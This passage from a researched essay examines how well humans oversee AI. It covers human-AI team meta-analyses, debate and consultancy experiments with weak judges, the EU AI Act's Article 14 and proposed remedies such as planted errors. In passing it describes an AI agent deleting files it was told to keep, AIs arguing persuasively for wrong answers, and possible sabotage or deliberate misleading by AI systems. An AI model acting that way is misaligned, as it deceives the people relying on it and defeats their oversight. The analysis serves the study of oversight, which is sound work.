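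An update suggests they were not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built AI agents that find new studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers only generative AI and includes 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Teams again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better partner working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies did not test the AI alone.

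The update has its own oversight problem because it relied on AI agents. Researchers checked the agents' work on samples of 30 papers at each stage, and another AI checked more. The update describes the human checks as small and acknowledges that different AI models may make similar errors. Still, two reviews of largely separate studies have now found average results in the same direction. But these averages come from ordinary test questions, so they are weak evidence of how well people catch rare, disastrous errors, for which oversight matters most.

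### What each response predicts

**Denial is likely to make overseers ignore correct warnings.** Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment underused the AI's good advice, but few thought the AI was inaccurate, so most were not in denial. The experiment therefore supports the predicted behaviour well, but it is doubtful that denial caused it. Where denial occurs, it will probably last longest among overseers who seldom learn whether they were right, as it did among clinical psychologists.

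**A profession that redefines its core skill is likely to leave the machine's main judgments unchecked.** If a profession decides that its real skill is something other than the task a machine has taken over, fewer of its members will practise that task. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to be accountable for outcomes however good AI becomes at diagnosis. But a doctor who rarely makes diagnoses would be poorly placed to notice a wrong one.

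There is little evidence for this prediction. Experienced translators may be leaving post-editing to newcomers, but low pay could explain that even if translators see their craft as they always did. Among mathematicians, redefining the craft may even improve oversight, since people who value understanding have a reason to work through a machine's proof. Comparing a profession's examinations from before and after the machine arrived would show whether the profession had stopped testing the skill needed to check the machine.

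**Teamwork between people and AI should help for a limited time.** Chess supports this prediction most clearly, because people went from improving an engine's play to adding little or nothing. The loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was the stronger partner also supports it, as does Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulation. In the simulation's evenly matched team, a manager who picked between the two players' moves at random scored between them, so mixing moves gained nothing over the better player. The team needed a manager who could tell whose move to prefer, and that became harder as the gap in strength grew.

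Some AI developers expect programming to follow the same course. In a 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that software was already in its "centaur phase" and that this phase might be very brief. It is hard to predict the timing from the games, because by Anicker's dates people could improve a chess engine's results for about 20 years, but a Go engine's for hardly any time. Software also involves more than one measurable task. Somebody has to decide what a program should do, and a person may keep contributing to that decision after AI writes better code than people do.

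**Deference to machines is likely to turn human approval into a formality.** In the Cologne mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists. Go commentators with an engine's estimate on screen had little reason to form an independent view. There is good evidence that people lean towards a machine's answer, but less evidence that they stop checking altogether. The radiologists who came to accept more of the blood-clot program's findings may simply have learned that it was usually right.

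A reviewer who always defers to the machine does harm when a hospital or regulator counts the reviewer's approval as a second opinion and so relies on the machine in cases where it otherwise would not. The deference itself does not raise the error rate.

### Whether the comparison is fair

People who expect oversight to work better than these predictions suggest can argue that checking is often easier than doing. Someone who cannot solve a hard sudoku can confirm a finished one in a minute, and a computer can check a formal proof of the four color theorem. This is a good reason to build automatic checks wherever a task allows them. But a radiologist can check the reading of a scan only by reading the scan again, and checking a translation requires understanding the source text.

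Questioning the AI is a possible substitute for an automatic check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Because the model's replies can influence which questions the person asks next, any guarantee about how often the person will be fooled has to hold whatever course the conversation has taken.

Another objection is that overseeing an AI's aims is different from matching its skill. A shop owner can catch an accountant stealing without being able to do the accounts, and a programmer can see that an AI agent has deleted files it was told to keep. The five communities offer almost no evidence about this, since chess players, for example, never had to judge whether an engine was serving its user's aims.

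The two are hard to separate when the misconduct is subtle, because an overseer has to find a weakness in a program before judging whether it is an honest mistake or sabotage. Respect for a system's skill could also lead overseers to trust its aims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that even highly trained judges may assume that a very competent system is also well aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended.

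Game engines also have fixed goals and do not try to mislead their users, so they are an imperfect model for systems that might. This difference makes the outlook for oversight worse. KataGo's blind spot for looped groups went unnoticed for years although nobody was hiding it, and mistakes would be harder to catch in an AI that argued for them. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which an AI argued for an assigned answer that was often wrong. Judges agreed more with stronger AIs, and so became less accurate.

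### Whether talking to the AI helps

A chess engine gives a move and a score, while a chatbot can explain its answer and respond to doubts. If engines were so hard to oversee because they didn't explain their moves, newer systems should be easier to oversee.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) offers encouraging evidence from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two AI models, was right 71 percent of the time alone, and people working with it did better still. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B raised it by an estimated 16 points, even though it was right only 39 percent of the time alone.

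People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they apparently did more than copy its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with a written explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The explanation alone did not protect people from the AI's mistakes, though a conversation may have.

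A less flattering explanation for the gains is that the AI's answers vary. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the AI had earlier given a wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. Some of the gains that Riedl and Weidmann found on "unsolvable" questions may also come from rephrasing the question to the AI.

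Skill at a task and skill at working with AI also only partly overlapped. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more from it, but were no better at solving problems alone. Similarly, chess players' results in ordinary games did not match their results when they played with a computer's help. If the same is true of professionals, the best radiologist in a department is not necessarily the best person to oversee its AI, and hospitals should test the two skills separately.

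### Experiments with weaker judges

Scalable oversight researchers study how a weaker judge, either a person or a simpler AI, can supervise a stronger system. The hardest part is evaluating answers on subjects the judge does not know.

Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their first guesses were right about 55 percent of the time. They then questioned a chatbot that they knew to be usually right, and their score rose to 71 percent. They would have scored 75 percent if they had always followed the chatbot's direct answers, because it had been right on exactly three of the four questions when asked directly.

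Before the conversation, half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better than the other half's, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They also moved less towards its answer overall, so reading both sides seems to have made them more sceptical of both right and wrong answers. In a second experiment, people could search the internet to check an AI's long answers. They became more confident in those answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

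These results are less hopeful than those of a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the AI for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. This works only while people know things the AI doesn't, and there are fewer such things each year.

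Those studies used old chatbots, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in five experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In a debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, and a person read the exchange and chose between them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the person could ask it questions.

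Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy stayed about the same, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The gain from debate is real but easy to overrate, because the debate group began below the 50 percent that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. If the debate had merely left everyone unsure, the group's score would still have risen by almost nine points. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

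These judgments were safer to use when people were confident in them. Judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for all judgments in the same data. Only about 28 percent of judgments were that confident, so an organisation would need another way to decide the rest. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones brought accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

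Companies might prefer AI judges, which are cheaper and faster, but debate helped them less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong AI solved programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker AI judged whether each solution was correct. In some conditions, another copy of the strong AI acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution.

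The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, where it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and code and puzzles are unusually easy to check.

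The critic made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, without making them noticeably more likely to reject a correct one. This matters more than the average gain. In the terms of the calculation, h rose and f stayed about the same, whereas simply telling overseers to be more suspicious would probably raise both. A critic can do better because it points to something specific that the judge can test, such as an input that makes the program fail.

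### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act tells developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
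- interrupt it safely.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job of overseeing to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include Article 14. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by the other European safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

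Article 14 lists sensible abilities for overseers to have but does not specify how many errors they should catch or how many correct answers they may wrongly change. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew about the AI's accuracy and were free to ignore its output, much as the article requires, yet the AI's help did not make them more accurate on average.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article, argues that people stay able to oversee a system by doing the work themselves, but the system now does that work. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and gradually loses the ability to sense when someone has left out a clause on purpose. The article concludes that better AI can make oversight weaker, and that a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should.

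Better AI can undermine human oversight even if overseers lose no skill. In the calculation, the overseer's abilities stay the same, but their checks go from useful to harmful as the machine improves. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the argument from skill loss, for which the evidence is still mixed because the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies point in opposite directions.

The article's test, whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI, is also too strict. The volunteers who confirmed the Riemann proof could not have found it, but they could check it with programs. Where no such tools exist, as with most scans and contracts, being able to do the work is much closer to being able to check it.

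### Remedies that the evidence supports

**Splitting the cases between people and AI** has the best support. In the Swedish screening trial, only the riskiest mammograms got a second reader, and radiologists found more cancers with far less reading. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although the studies may have differed in other ways. The earlier review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

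The calculation shows why splitting can work. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and marks 400 cases as doubtful, including 80 of those with errors. If the overseer from the illustration checks only those 400, they correct 40 errors and introduce 16, so the total falls from 100 to 76. Checking all 10,000 cases would raise it to 545.

Sending only the doubtful cases to people works only if the machine can identify them. KataGo gave confident evaluations of the looped groups it misjudged, and programs that estimate translation quality gave high scores to drafts in the wrong language. An organisation should therefore also have people check a random sample of the cases the machine rates as safe.

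Unaided practice is a reasonable precaution against skill loss, and the World Economic Forum's article compares it to pilots regularly flying without the autopilot. No study described here has tested whether scheduled practice keeps overseers competent. Such practice would also show how well people do without the machine. That measurement is needed to tell whether the person and the machine do better together than either does alone.

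**Planted errors** would measure how often an overseer catches a machine's mistakes, which Article 14 leaves unmeasured. An organisation can mix outputs it knows are wrong into the overseer's ordinary work. Adding outputs it knows are correct would show how often the overseer wrongly overrules the machine. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate the share caught to within ten percentage points. A machine that errs 1 percent of the time would take about 10,000 cases to make 100 errors on its own, and someone would still have to find them.

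Experiments such as the one in Cologne show that planted errors can reveal automation bias, but not that planting them in daily work makes people more careful. Overseers who expect traps may reject more correct answers, and a test with crude errors would be weak evidence of whether they catch subtle ones. The organisation must also remove every planted error before it can reach a patient or client.

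**Naming the machine source** has the weakest evidence but takes almost no effort. Kwak's study of Go broadcasts did not establish that viewers question an engine more when a commentator names it, and those viewers usually knew an engine was involved. The reader of a medical report or a legal translation may not know. A label could give the program, its version, and whether a person reached the same conclusion before seeing the program's output. The reader could then look up the program's record on similar cases and see whether the report contains one opinion or two.
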